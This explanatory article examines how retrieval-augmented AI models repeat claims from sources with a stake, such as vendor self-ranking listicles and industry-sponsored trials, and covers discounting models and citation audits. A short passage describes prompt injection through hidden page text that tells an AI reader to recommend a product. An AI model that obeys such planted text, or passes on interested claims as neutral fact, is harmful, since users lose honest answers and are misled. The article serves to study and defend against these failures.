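# Teaching retrieval-augmented models to discount sources with a stake in the claim

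## What an interested source is and how a model comes to repeat it

A retrieval-augmented model is a language model that answers a question using documents a search step has just fetched. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way when they search the web. Retrieval lets a model answer questions about prices and events missing from its training data, and it gives the reader links to follow. It also makes the answer depend on whoever wrote the pages, and many pages come from people who gain if the reader believes them. For example, a software company may rank its own product first, or a drug maker may pay for the study of its drug. Human readers usually discount such claims somewhat once they notice the writer's stake. Getting a model to do the same, and only when warranted, takes work on the search step, the training and the tests.

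In 2026 the journalist Will Oremus asked ChatGPT for the "best way to set up an online storefront". The first option was Shopify, which sells software for running online shops, and the answer's citations included Shopify's own rankings of such software. Oremus reported in The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized* that Shopify has at least 60 ranked lists on its blog and always puts itself first, though the runners-up vary. A "best of" list that includes the publisher's own product is called a self-promotional listicle. Such pages make up 34% to 47% of the listicles that search and AI platforms cite on software questions, according to Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study*.

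In one of these lists, Shopify compares 11 platforms for 2026. It calls itself "the easiest, most reliable way to start an online store" and names no drawback in its own entry. Shopify says Wix, in second place, "lacks inventory management tools", and the entries for BigCommerce and Adobe Commerce each include a story about a merchant who left for Shopify. The page also gives every platform's rating on G2, a site that collects user reviews of software, but those ratings do not explain the order. Shopify, WooCommerce and Squarespace all have 4.4 out of 5, yet WooCommerce and Squarespace are ranked fifth and sixth. OpenCart, ranked last, has a higher rating than Wix.

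Shopify may still be a sensible choice for a new shop, and Oremus could not tell from the answer how ChatGPT had arrived at the recommendation. But the citation leads back to Shopify, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### From the question to the citation

A retrieval-augmented model turns a user's question into a cited answer in six stages: query, search, ranking, selection into the context, generation and citation. Companies publish only part of how their systems work, and some merge two of the stages, but the order is much the same everywhere.

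The system begins by turning the user's words into search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of someone in San Francisco who asks for good restaurants nearby. ChatGPT may send a search provider the query "top restaurants San Francisco", then send narrower queries after looking at the first results. The wording of a query favours some pages over others before any are retrieved. If the system shortens the storefront question in the same way, to something like "best ecommerce platforms 2026", the query is close to the title of a vendor's listicle. A query for independent tests, or for complaints from merchants, would return different pages.

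The search engine then returns candidates with limited information about where each one came from. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for developers who give Claude access to the web, lists four fields for a search result: the address, the title, the date of the last update and the content in encrypted form. None of these fields records who owns the site, who funded the work or any payment for it. In the Shopify case the address reveals the stake, because the domain and the top-ranked product share a name, but a reviewer's address doesn't show that the reviewer lives on commissions.

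Ranking puts the candidates in order. A common method uses a neural network to turn the query and each passage into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The score of a passage d for a query q is then the dot product of the two:

s(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Both vectors come from text alone. The author's employer is not an input, so if Shopify and a university laboratory published the same paragraph, the two copies would get the same score. Motive could affect the score only through the wording, which the interested party chooses. *GroundedGEO* (2026) notes that when a ranker receives only the candidates' text, a page full of verifiable facts and a page of unsupported claims that match the query can look alike on the surface. Generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing or placing web content so that AI answers will cite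 or repeat it, exploits this. Commercial rankers do use other signals. OpenAI mentions "multiple factors" meant to favour relevant and reliable pages but doesn't name them, and ownership could be one. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that most of the variation in which pages get cited arises in retrieval, before the model starts writing, so the early stages still matter a great deal.

Many systems pass only parts of long pages into the context, the text the model works from as it writes. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, built a benchmark of questions whose search results may disagree. They used full pages because the short snippets from Google Search often left out the context a reader needs to reconcile two sources. They then cut each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and selected the most relevant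 windows by their dot product with the query. Anthropic's newer tool versions have Claude write and run code that filters the results before they reach the context. Both methods select for relevance to the question. A publisher's disclosure, such as "we earn a commission on purchases", has little bearing on which platform is best, so it can be filtered out before the model reads it.

During generation, the model combines the selected passages with what it learned in training. It can detect the stake at this stage, because a current model can identify who makes Shopify and state that the company ranks itself first. It can also repeat the company's claim without attribution, so the answer no longer shows who made it. *GEO-Flag* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary search, where the user sees competing results and their sources. A single synthesised answer shows much less of that. The citation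 restores some of this information for a reader who looks at the link, but by then the vendor's ranking may already have shaped the answer.

### Stakes belong to claims

An *interested source* is one with a *stake* in the claim at issue, meaning that its author or funder can expect to gain or lose if readers believe the claim. An *independent source* has no stake in the claim and did not copy its evidence from a party that has one. The *discount* is how much less a claim moves the model's belief because of the source's stake.

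All four terms describe a source in relation to a particular claim, so different terms can apply to the same website depending on the claim. The maker of a laptop is the best source for its weight, because it has the figure from its own production line and customers could easily catch a false one by weighing the laptop. The maker's claim that the laptop beats its rivals carries little information, because few people can check it so simply and the maker would probably say it whether or not it was true. Shopify's list contains both sorts of claim a few lines apart. Shopify is the best source for the price of its Basic plan, $29 a month, because it bills the customers. But almost any informed outsider would be a better source for the claim "easiest, most reliable".

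Google makes a similar distinction in its 2024 guidelines for the people who rate its search results. A local business's profile page may be the authoritative source for what is on sale there now, but a "review" by a product's manufacturer, or by an influencer the manufacturer pays, is less trustworthy because of the conflict of interest.

The Federal Trade Commission (2025), which polices deceptive advertising in the US, requires endorsers to disclose any connection with the seller that might materially affect "the weight or credibility of the endorsement" and that the audience does not expect. In one of its examples, a tennis player appears on a talk show in a sportswear company's clothes and praises the clinic that did her laser eye surgery. Both the clinic and the company pay her. She has to disclose her contract with the clinic, but not the one with the sportswear company, because she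 makes no claim about the clothes.

Under the same rules, if a drug company pays a substantial share of a study's costs, an advertisement that cites the findings should mention the payment, even if an outside organisation designed and ran the study. A coffee blogger who writes independently but earns a share of each sale through links should disclose that too. The blogger gains when a reader buys something through the links, but if every machine paid the same commission, the blogger would have no financial reason to prefer one machine over another. A retrieval-augmented model should therefore discount "you should upgrade" more than "this one is quieter than that one".

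Unlike the definition of a stake, the legal test depends on what the audience expects. A film star in a television commercial for food need not mention the fee, since viewers assume there is one, but the star still has a stake. The difference matters because when a model repeats the star's words in an answer, readers don't see the commercial break that made the payment obvious to viewers.

A source with no stake in a claim may still not be independent. A hobbyist with no ties to Shopify who writes up "the top five platforms" from Shopify's blog has no stake, but the page adds nothing to what Shopify already claimed. *GEO-Flag* describes a deliberate version, in which an operator publishes a false claim on one website and cites it from another. Some companies hide their stake. The Federal Trade Commission gives the example of a trampoline manufacturer that runs a review site in the name of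 an independent trampoline institute. In a December template for warning letters, the Federal Trade Commission (2025) stated that a business may not pass off a site it controls as a source of independent reviews, but a model cannot assume that every business complies.

Refusing to use any interested source would be simple, but it would discard the $29 figure. The goal is *selective discounting*, which means giving interested claims less weight where the stake makes them less informative and leaving the others at full weight. Its opposite, *blanket scepticism*, lowers trust in all sources, or in all commercial ones, whether or not their claims are sound.

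### Errors, hidden instructions and unsupported citations

Many web pages are wrong by accident. Cattan and colleagues give the example of three pages that count 37, 38 and 35 countries with same-sex marriage, depending on when each was written. Another page dates the fifth season of *Prison Break* to 30 May 2017, which is the day it ended; it began on 4 April. More pages, or newer ones, tend to correct mistakes like these, but they don't correct the errors of a source with a stake in the claim, because those errors all lean the same way. Shopify's other 59 lists, for example, add nothing to the first.

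The benchmark sorts its questions into five categories (no conflict, complementary answers, conflicting opinions or research, outdated information, misinformation), none of which is based on whether a source benefits from its claim. If two vendors each published a ranking with themselves on top, the natural category would be conflicting opinions. The prescribed behaviour would then be a neutral summary of both sides, even though both rankings are advertisements.

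Hidden instructions are a security problem, usually called prompt injection. Someone puts text in a web page, perhaps in white letters on a white background, that tells any AI system reading it to recommend a certain product. The attack works when the model treats text it should only read as a command, and the defence is to keep the two apart. That defence does not stop an interested claim such as "Shopify is the easiest way to start an online store", because the claim contains no command. It is ordinary, low-quality evidence, and the model has to judge how much weight to give it.

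Repeating an interested source is different from citing a page that does not support the sentence attached to it, and this is the distinction that matters most for measurement. Early audits of AI search engines looked for unsupported citations and found many. OpenAI tells users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. If a model answers "Shopify is the easiest way to start an online store" and links to Shopify's list, a user who checks will find the claim there nearly word for word. This check only establishes that the source made the claim, so a vendor's page passes as easily as a testing laboratory's.

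Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, define the other fault exactly, for one answer and one source at a time. An auditor makes four judgements, each 1, 0 or unresolved:

- I: the source has a relationship to the thing the user asked about.
- A: the answer adopts the source's claim.
- M: the relationship affects how a reader should interpret that claim.
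- D: the answer discloses the relationship adequately.

If the auditor can settle all four judgements, the result is I × A × M × (1 − D). It equals 1 only when the answer adopts a claim, the source's relationship matters to that claim, and the answer omits the relationship. If any judgement is unresolved, the result is too, so a missing ownership record doesn't count as proof of independence. The auditor records citation support separately, and it doesn't affect the result. Zhou and colleagues have run the rule only on synthetic records with the judgements already filled in, so they have defined the fault but haven't shown that anyone can detect it reliably.

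In the storefront case, I is 1 because Shopify owns the product, and M is 1 because owning a ranked product makes the ranking doubtful. A is harder to determine, because Oremus could see that ChatGPT cited the lists but not how much they contributed to the answer. If the answer puts Shopify first because of the lists and doesn't mention whose they are, the result is 1. If it adds "in Shopify's own ranking", the result is 0. The result is also 0 if the answer takes only the monthly price from the page, because M is then 0.

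A model can get a result of 0 and still give the claim the wrong weight. Its answer can name the vendor but recommend the product on the vendor's word, which discloses the stake without discounting the claim. The Federal Trade Commission considers disclosure inadequate in a similar case, when a headphone review site sells the top places in its rankings, because the payments determine the order.

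## Deciding how much an interested claim should count

A claim is evidence to the extent that its source is likelier to make it if it is true than if it is false. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule, the basic formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the ratio into a new belief:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × P(claim | true) / P(claim | false)

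Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so 30% is odds of 3 to 7. A stake usually matters because it makes a source more likely to make the claim when it is false, which raises the ratio's denominator. A vendor gains by calling its product the best whether or not it is, so it will often say so falsely, and the ratio falls towards 1, where the claim doesn't change the odds. The rule has no separate penalty for commercial sources, so a claim that a vendor would almost never make falsely keeps its weight.

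### One laptop and several sources

Suppose a user asks whether a laptop is the best in its class, and the model starts with a 30% probability that it is. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Probability of the claim if the laptop is the best | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tester: "the best" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 79% |
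| Vendor: "the best" | 0.99 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 32% |
| Independent tester: "not the best" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 5% |
| Vendor: "not the best" | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4% |
| Vendor: "runs 20 hours on a charge" | 0.635 | 0.185 | 3.4 | 60% |

The vendor is even more likely than the tester to praise a good laptop. But its praise raises the probability that the laptop is good by only two percentage points, because it would have praised a worse laptop nine times in ten. On a logarithmic scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, the vendor's claim has about 4% of the weight of the tester's, a discount of about 96%. Shopify's lists are probably no better a guide to Shopify's own rank.

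The same bias makes a vendor's admission informative. When the vendor concedes that its laptop is not the best, the probability drops to 4%, slightly lower than after a bad verdict from the tester. Lawyers call such a remark a statement against interest, and a model that ignored all vendors would miss it. But a concession is this informative only if it hurts the vendor. A maker that admits its laptop comes in only two colours loses few sales and may gain a reputation for frankness, so the remark is good evidence only about the colours.

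The claim in the last row is a checkable specification backed by legal liability. Suppose that 65% of the best laptops and 15% of the others run for 20 hours in a standard test, which makes 30% overall. A maker whose laptop passes advertises the figure with probability 0.95. Any other maker would have to lie, and does so with probability only 0.05 because customers, competitors or a regulator could catch the lie. The likelihood ratio for the battery claim itself is therefore 19, and the claim raises the probability that the laptop runs for 20 hours from 30% to 89%.

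The vendor's claim about the battery is also evidence about whether the laptop is the best. Vendors make the claim about the best laptops with probability 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.635, and about the others with probability 0.185, so the belief that this laptop is the best rises to 60%. The battery claim is therefore far better evidence on this question than the vendor's direct claim that the laptop is the best.

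Suppose the search returns five pages with the vendor's ranking copied word for word. Likelihood ratios multiply only if each source would decide independently whether to make the claim. Someone who copies the page produces the same words whether or not they are true, so each copy has a ratio of 1 and the belief stays at 32%. A model that counted all five pages separately would reach 41%, and with 60 copies it would reach 99%. Copies of the tester's report should also count only once. Counting them separately raises the belief faster, to 97% with just two copies.

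### Deriving the discount from the speaker's motives

One way to estimate the two probabilities that Bayes' rule requires is to consider what the speaker wants. Psychologists use the term *motivational vigilance* for considering a speaker's intentions and incentives when deciding how much to believe them. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) works out how an ideal reasoner would do this.

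They began with the Rational Speech Acts framework, a theory in which a listener interprets words by asking why the speaker chose them over others. Earlier versions mostly assumed that the speaker wants to help. Oktar and colleagues let the speaker want something as well. If the listener takes an action a, such as buying the laptop, the listener receives a reward R_L(a) and the speaker receives R_S(a). The speaker cares about a mixture of the two:

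R_joint(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

The number λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. The speaker then chooses an utterance u according to what a trusting listener would do on hearing it:

P(u | R_L, R_S, λ) ∝ exp[ β × Σₐ R_joint(a) × π(a | u) ]

Here π(a | u) is the probability that the trusting listener takes action a after hearing u. The number β sets how reliably the speaker picks the utterance that pays best. A vigilant listener knows all this and reasons back from the words to the quality of the product:

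P(R_L | u) ∝ Σ P(u | R_L, R_S, λ) × P(R_L) × P(R_S) × P(λ)

The sum runs over the possible values of R_S and λ, so the listener doesn't have to be certain of the speaker's motives. The formula is Bayes' rule again, with the probability of the speaker's choice of words as the likelihood.

A simplified version can be used to calculate numbers for the laptop. A shop assistant recommends either this laptop or a rival, and a trusting customer buys whichever one the assistant names. The better laptop is worth 1 to the customer and the other is worth 0. A commission is worth 1 to the assistant, and β is 4. If the customer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that this laptop is the better one, a recommendation of it affects that belief as follows.

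| Assistant's benevolence (λ) | No commission | Commission on this laptop | Paid only if the customer gets the better laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 46% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 91% | 96% |

In the middle cell, if this laptop is the worse one, recommending it gives the assistant a joint reward of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Recommending the rival gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, which is the same, so the assistant recommends each with probability 0.5. If this laptop is the better one, the assistant recommends it with probability 0.98. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.5, or about 2, and the belief that this laptop is the better one rises to 46%.

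The commission lowers the half-selfish assistant's credibility by 30 points and the benevolent one's by only three. A wholly selfish assistant is useless even without a commission, because such an assistant has no reason to name one laptop over the other. Oktar and colleagues also found that selfish speakers were completely discounted in their simulation, which had three possible actions and β set to 10. In the last column, the assistant has a large stake but deserves almost full trust, because the assistant gains only when the customer does.

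People follow this pattern fairly well in questionnaires. Oktar and colleagues asked 77 people to imagine that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended a credit card for a referral bonus of $0 to $1,000. Ratings of the card fell as the bonus grew. When the recommender was a stranger, ratings fell below the neutral point, so some participants apparently took the recommendation as a sign that the card was bad.

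*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) reports a larger version with 626 people, which added house purchases and medical prescriptions. Across the 16 combinations of speaker and incentive, the average answers correlated with the rational model's predictions between 0.94 and 0.99. However, a crude rule that subtracts the speaker's incentive from their benevolence fitted the answers about as well.

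A second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished the rational model from the crude rule by having the speaker and listener share the reward. For example, the recommender and the new cardholder split the referral bonus. Larger bonuses now raised trust, as the rational model predicts. The crude rule's predictions correlated negatively with the average answers in all three scenarios, at −0.59 for credit cards. The researchers had excluded 83 people who did not understand that the rewards were shared, so the result applies to people who understand the incentive.

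Language models can also learn the crude rule "more stake, less trust" if every stake in the training data conflicts with the reader's interest. A model that learns this rule can still pass any test built the same way. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the rational model as their benchmark for language models in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*

### Cheap talk, verifiable facts and silence

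The speaker in the vigilance model plans for a trusting listener. Economists have studied what happens when the speaker expects the listener to be suspicious, and the outcome depends heavily on whether the listener can check the message.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that the receiver cannot verify and that don't directly affect either party's payoff. They showed that when the sender's and receiver's preferences differ, the sender can convey only which of several broad ranges the truth lies in, but can convey more when their preferences are closer.

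Suppose a laptop's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The reader wants to estimate it correctly, but the reviewer wants the reader's estimate to be 10 points too high. Exact scores would be useless, because the reviewer would inflate them and the reader would stop taking them at face value. But the reviewer can still convey some information by calling laptops below 30 "ordinary" and those above 30 "good". The reader then estimates the middle of the range, which is 15 for "ordinary" and 65 for "good". For a 30-point laptop, the reviewer wants an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both, so neither word is better for the reviewer. The reviewer prefers "ordinary" for any worse laptop and "good" for any better one.

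The lowest quality that a reviewer will call "good" falls as the reviewer's bias grows. At a bias of 25 points it reaches zero, so the reviewer calls every laptop "good" and the word gives no information about quality. A vendor that wants the highest possible rating whatever the quality is even more biased, so a reader should learn nothing about quality from its claim of "easiest, most reliable".

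Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered the opposite case, in which a seller can hide any of the data about a product but cannot misreport it, perhaps because a demonstration would expose the lie or the law forbids it. If the data is a battery score from 1 to 10, a seller with a 10 will publish it. An omitted score then means 9 at most, so a seller with a 9 publishes too, and so on down to the lowest score. The buyer should therefore assume the worst about anything missing, and the seller's best reply is to disclose everything. This result requires that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back.

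Most advertising falls between these cases, since a vendor can lie but may be penalized for it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers this kind of communication. The battery claim in the laptop example is one of these intermediate cases. Its denominator is low because the vendor expects to be penalized for a false figure, and it would be higher if the vendor were anonymous or out of reach of the courts.

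Leaving out a claim also has a likelihood ratio. In the example, the maker of a 20-hour laptop leaves out the figure with probability 0.05, and any other maker does so with probability 0.95. A page without the figure lowers the probability of a 20-hour battery from 30% to 2%. If half of all makers omit battery life for unrelated reasons, such as lack of space, the missing figure lowers the probability only to 19%.

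A retrieval-augmented model often receives only selected passages, so a figure that seems to be missing may be in the next paragraph of the original page. Unless the model has seen the whole page, it should infer almost nothing from missing information.

### How much company funding changes drug trials

Medicine has the best measurements of how a stake in a claim changes what sources report. Most trial reports name their funders, so researchers can compare sponsored trials with other trials of similar drugs.

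The largest such comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review found 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Together, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

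Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. For harms, the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, too wide to show whether funding made a difference.

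Lundh and colleagues also compared the studies on the standard measures of bias. They found no difference in the risk of bias from how trials assigned patients to treatments, concealed those assignments, kept track of patients or reported outcomes. Sponsored studies were 1.25 times as likely to be at low risk of bias on blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard measures cannot explain the sponsors' more favourable results. A language model that judged trials by their methods sections alone would therefore trust sponsored trials at least as much as the others.

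Sponsored studies were also less likely to have conclusions that agreed with their own results (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers). A model should therefore take the findings from the results and be more careful with the conclusions.

These risk ratios compare one group of studies with another, regardless of whether the drugs work, so they are not likelihood ratios. They can be roughly converted with some assumptions. Suppose 30% of tested drugs work and independent trials are as reliable as the laptop tester, with favourable results for 90% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. Independent trials are then favourable for 34% of drugs. Sponsored trials, at 1.27 times that rate, are favourable for 43%. If all the extra favourable results come from drugs that don't work, sponsored trials are favourable for 23% of those drugs.

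The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 3.9, so a favourable sponsored trial raises the belief from 30% to 63%, compared with 79% for an independent one. On the logarithmic scale, the sponsored trial keeps about three-fifths of its weight, while the vendor's boast kept 4%. Discounting the trial as heavily as an advertisement would discard most of its evidence. Even the smaller discount may be too large, because companies may pay to test the more promising drugs.

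*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of trials with mixed funding. Trials of successful drugs are probably cited more often, so these rates are likely higher than for trials in general.

The direction of the sponsorship effect can also change. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal studies of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, and found smaller effects in the industry-sponsored ones. One plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs an accurate answer, since it would lose money testing a drug that doesn't work. A fixed discount for company funding would therefore get the effect sizes wrong, even though 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored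 studies had conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 others.

### The objection that motive is irrelevant

Logic textbooks treat rejecting a claim because of the speaker's interests as a fallacy, called the circumstantial ad hominem. Whether a vendor's arithmetic is right doesn't depend on what the vendor earns. By the same reasoning, once a reader knows how a trial was run, the funder's name should not affect how much the reader trusts the results.

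The statistician Jonathan Sterne took a similar position at a Cochrane symposium. Part of his argument in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (Sterne, 2013) is that skilled professionals run companies' trials according to documented procedures, and that there is little evidence that their methods are worse or that fraud is more common.

The objection is correct when the reader can check a claim completely. If a vendor publishes a mathematical proof, its stake has no bearing on whether the proof is valid. The objection is also right that motive makes no difference under Bayes' rule once the reader knows everything else that influenced the claim. But even a good methods section describes only the study that someone chose to publish, not any that were withheld.

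Suppose the laptop's vendor commissions ten independent tests, each as reliable as before, and publishes only a favourable one. If the laptop is the best, at least one test will almost certainly find that it is. If it is not, each test still has a 10% chance of a wrong verdict, so the chance of at least one favourable result is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Even though the published test has flawless methods and an honest author, its likelihood ratio is 1.5 instead of 9, and it raises the belief to only 40%. A reader can't tell from the report whether it was the only test or one selected from ten, but the vendor's stake is a reason to suspect it was selected.

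Drug companies have published selectively in much this way. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), led by the psychiatrist Erick Turner, compared published trials with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. Companies had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive and 14 of the other 36, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*. In the published literature, 94% of trials looked positive, while the FDA judged 51% of the 74 trials positive, as American Medical News (2008) reported.

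These figures give a likelihood ratio based on real data. About 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive, but the regulator had considered only 37 of those positive, which leaves about 11 that it had not. A positive publication therefore followed 37 of 38 positive trials and about 11 of the 36 others, a likelihood ratio of about 3. Failure to publish was stronger evidence, since 22 of the 23 unpublished trials were not positive. But only someone with the regulator's list would have known that those trials existed, and so met Milgrom's condition that the buyer can detect withholding.

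Sterne accepts most of this. He attributes the problem to unpublished studies, selectively reported outcomes and the choice of what to compare a drug with. For the flu drug Tamiflu, he sees little sense in marking down each published trial, because the bias is in the combined analysis that leaves out negative trials. He wants reviewers to display conflicts of interest and to search especially hard for missing results where a company supplied most of the evidence. He and those who would add funding to the checklist disagree mainly about where to record the problem.

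A model answering from one or two retrieved pages usually can't spend months searching trial registries, as a team of reviewers can, so it uses the funder's identity as a substitute for that search. The discount should shrink as the model verifies more, for instance by finding that a registry lists no other trials of the drug.

Sterne's main example also shows why a model should separate a source's data from its interpretation. A trial funded by Merck compared the company's painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had five times the risk of a heart attack. The researchers, who all worked for Merck or had financial ties to it, suggested that this was because naproxen protects the heart, not because Vioxx harms it. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because of its cardiovascular risk, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Readers who rejected the paper because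 of its funding would have missed the warning in its data, as would readers who accepted its explanation.

Sponsors can influence the evidence before a study begins. In Medical Xpress (2017), Cochrane reviewers list ways they do this, starting with how a study frames its question. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, found that 49% of 295 papers in leading journals had recent ties to technology companies. The ties were especially common in research on why users share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. This doesn't prove that the companies caused the pattern. But if a company supports only researchers whose topics suit it, every paper can be sound while the literature as a whole is slanted. Discounting individual findings will not correct that slant, so a model would have to look for the questions that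 nobody funded.

### When people know the stake and still discount too little

People who know that a source has a stake in a claim may still discount the claim too little. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with jars of coins. Participants estimated the value of a jar they could see only briefly and from a distance, with help from an adviser who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate and others if it was high. The experimenters varied whether the estimators learned of the adviser's incentive.

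*Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) summarises two unwelcome effects from Cain and colleagues' work. People who learn of a conflict of interest don't discount the advice enough, and disclosure sometimes increases their trust. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may also feel free to exaggerate. Such exaggeration lowers the likelihood ratio of the advice, so a discount that was right before the disclosure is too small afterwards. A model should not reduce its discount because a page discloses commissions.

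This is compatible with the near-perfect correlations in the credit card experiments, because a correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It can be perfect even if people apply half the right discount every time. Unlike the coins, which had an exact value, the imaginary credit cards also had no true quality to compare the answers with.

Training a language model on human ratings of sponsored claims may therefore teach it to rank sources correctly but discount the interested ones too little. In the laptop example, a model that put the probability at 79% after the tester's praise and 60% after the vendor's would rank the two correctly, but on the stated assumptions the second figure should be 32%.

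## Measuring how often current systems rely on interested sources

The more interested claims a model reads, the more harm it does by discounting them too little. Marketing firms and academics have counted the pages that AI search tools cite, and their headline results seem to contradict each other. Some report that the tools favour independent coverage, others that companies' own pages dominate. Much of the disagreement arises because they counted different things. Many of the marketing firms also sell help with appearing in AI answers, so they have a stake in their own findings.

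### Lists that vendors publish about themselves

In October 2026 Convex Works and Minuttia, a marketing agency for software companies, published a study of 18,084 questions about software. The two firms turned a list of brands into questions buyers might ask. Most were requests for alternatives to a product (11,525) or comparisons between products (6,363). The firms put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, the AI search engine Perplexity, ordinary Google Search, and AI Overviews, the summaries Google writes above its results. They labelled each cited page by its author and type.

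Self-promotional listicles made up 34% to 47% of all the listicles cited, and their share ranged from 12% in some categories of software to 76% in others. Among the self-promotional listicles, 87% ranked the vendor's product first and only 16% clearly disclosed the vendor's connection, so the model usually has to infer the stake from the web address. The 20 most-cited vendors received only 6% of the citations, so blocking them by name would hardly change the total.

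These figures apply to questions that ask for alternatives to a named product. Such questions favor vendors because the product's competitors have written lists of alternatives, and few other people have a reason to write one. The share of interested sources could be much lower for questions about kettles or medicines.

The 87% may also be a little high for serious comparisons. Growth Memo, a marketing newsletter whose author advises companies on such pages, reviewed 434 listicles owned by vendors that sell to businesses. Only 83 compared the vendor with genuine competitors, and 62 of those (75%) put the vendor first.

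Scrunch, a firm that helps brands appear in AI answers, used a narrower definition, counting a list as self-promoting only if it ranked its publisher first. *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes the study, which covered about 10,000 pages that seven AI services cited between 17 May and 30 June 2026. Of the nearly 8,000 pages Scrunch could classify, a third were comparisons, and about 30% of those ranked their own publisher first. Under the same definition, Minuttia's figures give 87% of 34% to 47%, or 30% to 41% of listicles, so the two studies roughly agree.

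Self-promoting lists make up about 10% of all the pages Scrunch classified. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* also found a share of about one in ten, among 232,000 citations collected between December 2025 and February 2026. The two figures probably agree partly by chance. Peec AI, which sells AI search analytics, tracked only the 1,000 listicles that each platform retrieved most in a given week, while Minuttia and its partner found that self-promotional lists generally come from smaller sites. Peec AI also identified these lists by matching the site's name to a product on the list, which misses any vendor that publishes under another name.

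### Reviewers who earn commissions

Some publishers other than vendors also have a stake. GetCited, a Berlin agency, counted pages that disclose income from affiliate links, partners or advertising. A high count is good publicity for the agency's own service. Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, points out that the agency earns its money by getting clients into comparison articles, in the hope that AI tools will then recommend them.

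GetCited and a research partner wrote 3,334 English questions, such as "which payroll software should I choose?", about 748 types of product and service. In April 2026 an analytics company ran them through ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Perplexity. A program then loaded every cited page, looked for 22 markers of commercial content, and counted known shopping sections such as Forbes Advisor and Wirecutter.

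Of 106,758 citations, 25.4% led to a page with a disclosed commercial interest. Most of these were reviews and comparisons that earn commissions. The share falls to 20.5% if each address counts only once. Excluding wrongly flagged pages could lower the result by a few points, and including pages that hide their commercial ties would raise it by an unknown amount.

Only 22.5% of ChatGPT's citations led to commercial pages, but 91% of its answers with usable sources cited at least one, because it cited 19 sources on average. If commercial pages were spread randomly across answers, the figure would be 99% (1 − 0.775¹⁹), so they are somewhat concentrated in certain answers. Most of the sources were commercial in 5% of ChatGPT's answers and 17% of Perplexity's. Those answers are more worrying than ones with one affiliate review among 18 other pages, since the model has little to check the interested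 claims against.

### Why the audits disagree

*Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen and Chen, 2025), a University of Toronto study, reports that AI search overwhelmingly favours "earned" media, the marketing term for coverage that a company doesn't publish itself. The group generated 1,000 requests, such as "Rank the best smartphones from 1 to 10", and sent them to Google and to a version of GPT with web search. The same version of GPT also sorted the cited sites into brand, social and earned. For software questions in the United States, GPT's sources were 72.7% earned and 26.7% brand, while Google's were 45.4% earned and 43.7% brand. For consumer electronics, GPT's earned share reached 92.1%.

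Yext reported nearly the opposite, finding that 86% of citations in AI answers come from sources that brands control, according to Russell in *First-party websites, product listings dominate AI search citations*. Yext sells software for managing companies' websites and directory listings, the sources it found to be dominant. Search Engine Land reported that the analysis covered 6.8 million citations from 1.6 million queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July and August 2025.

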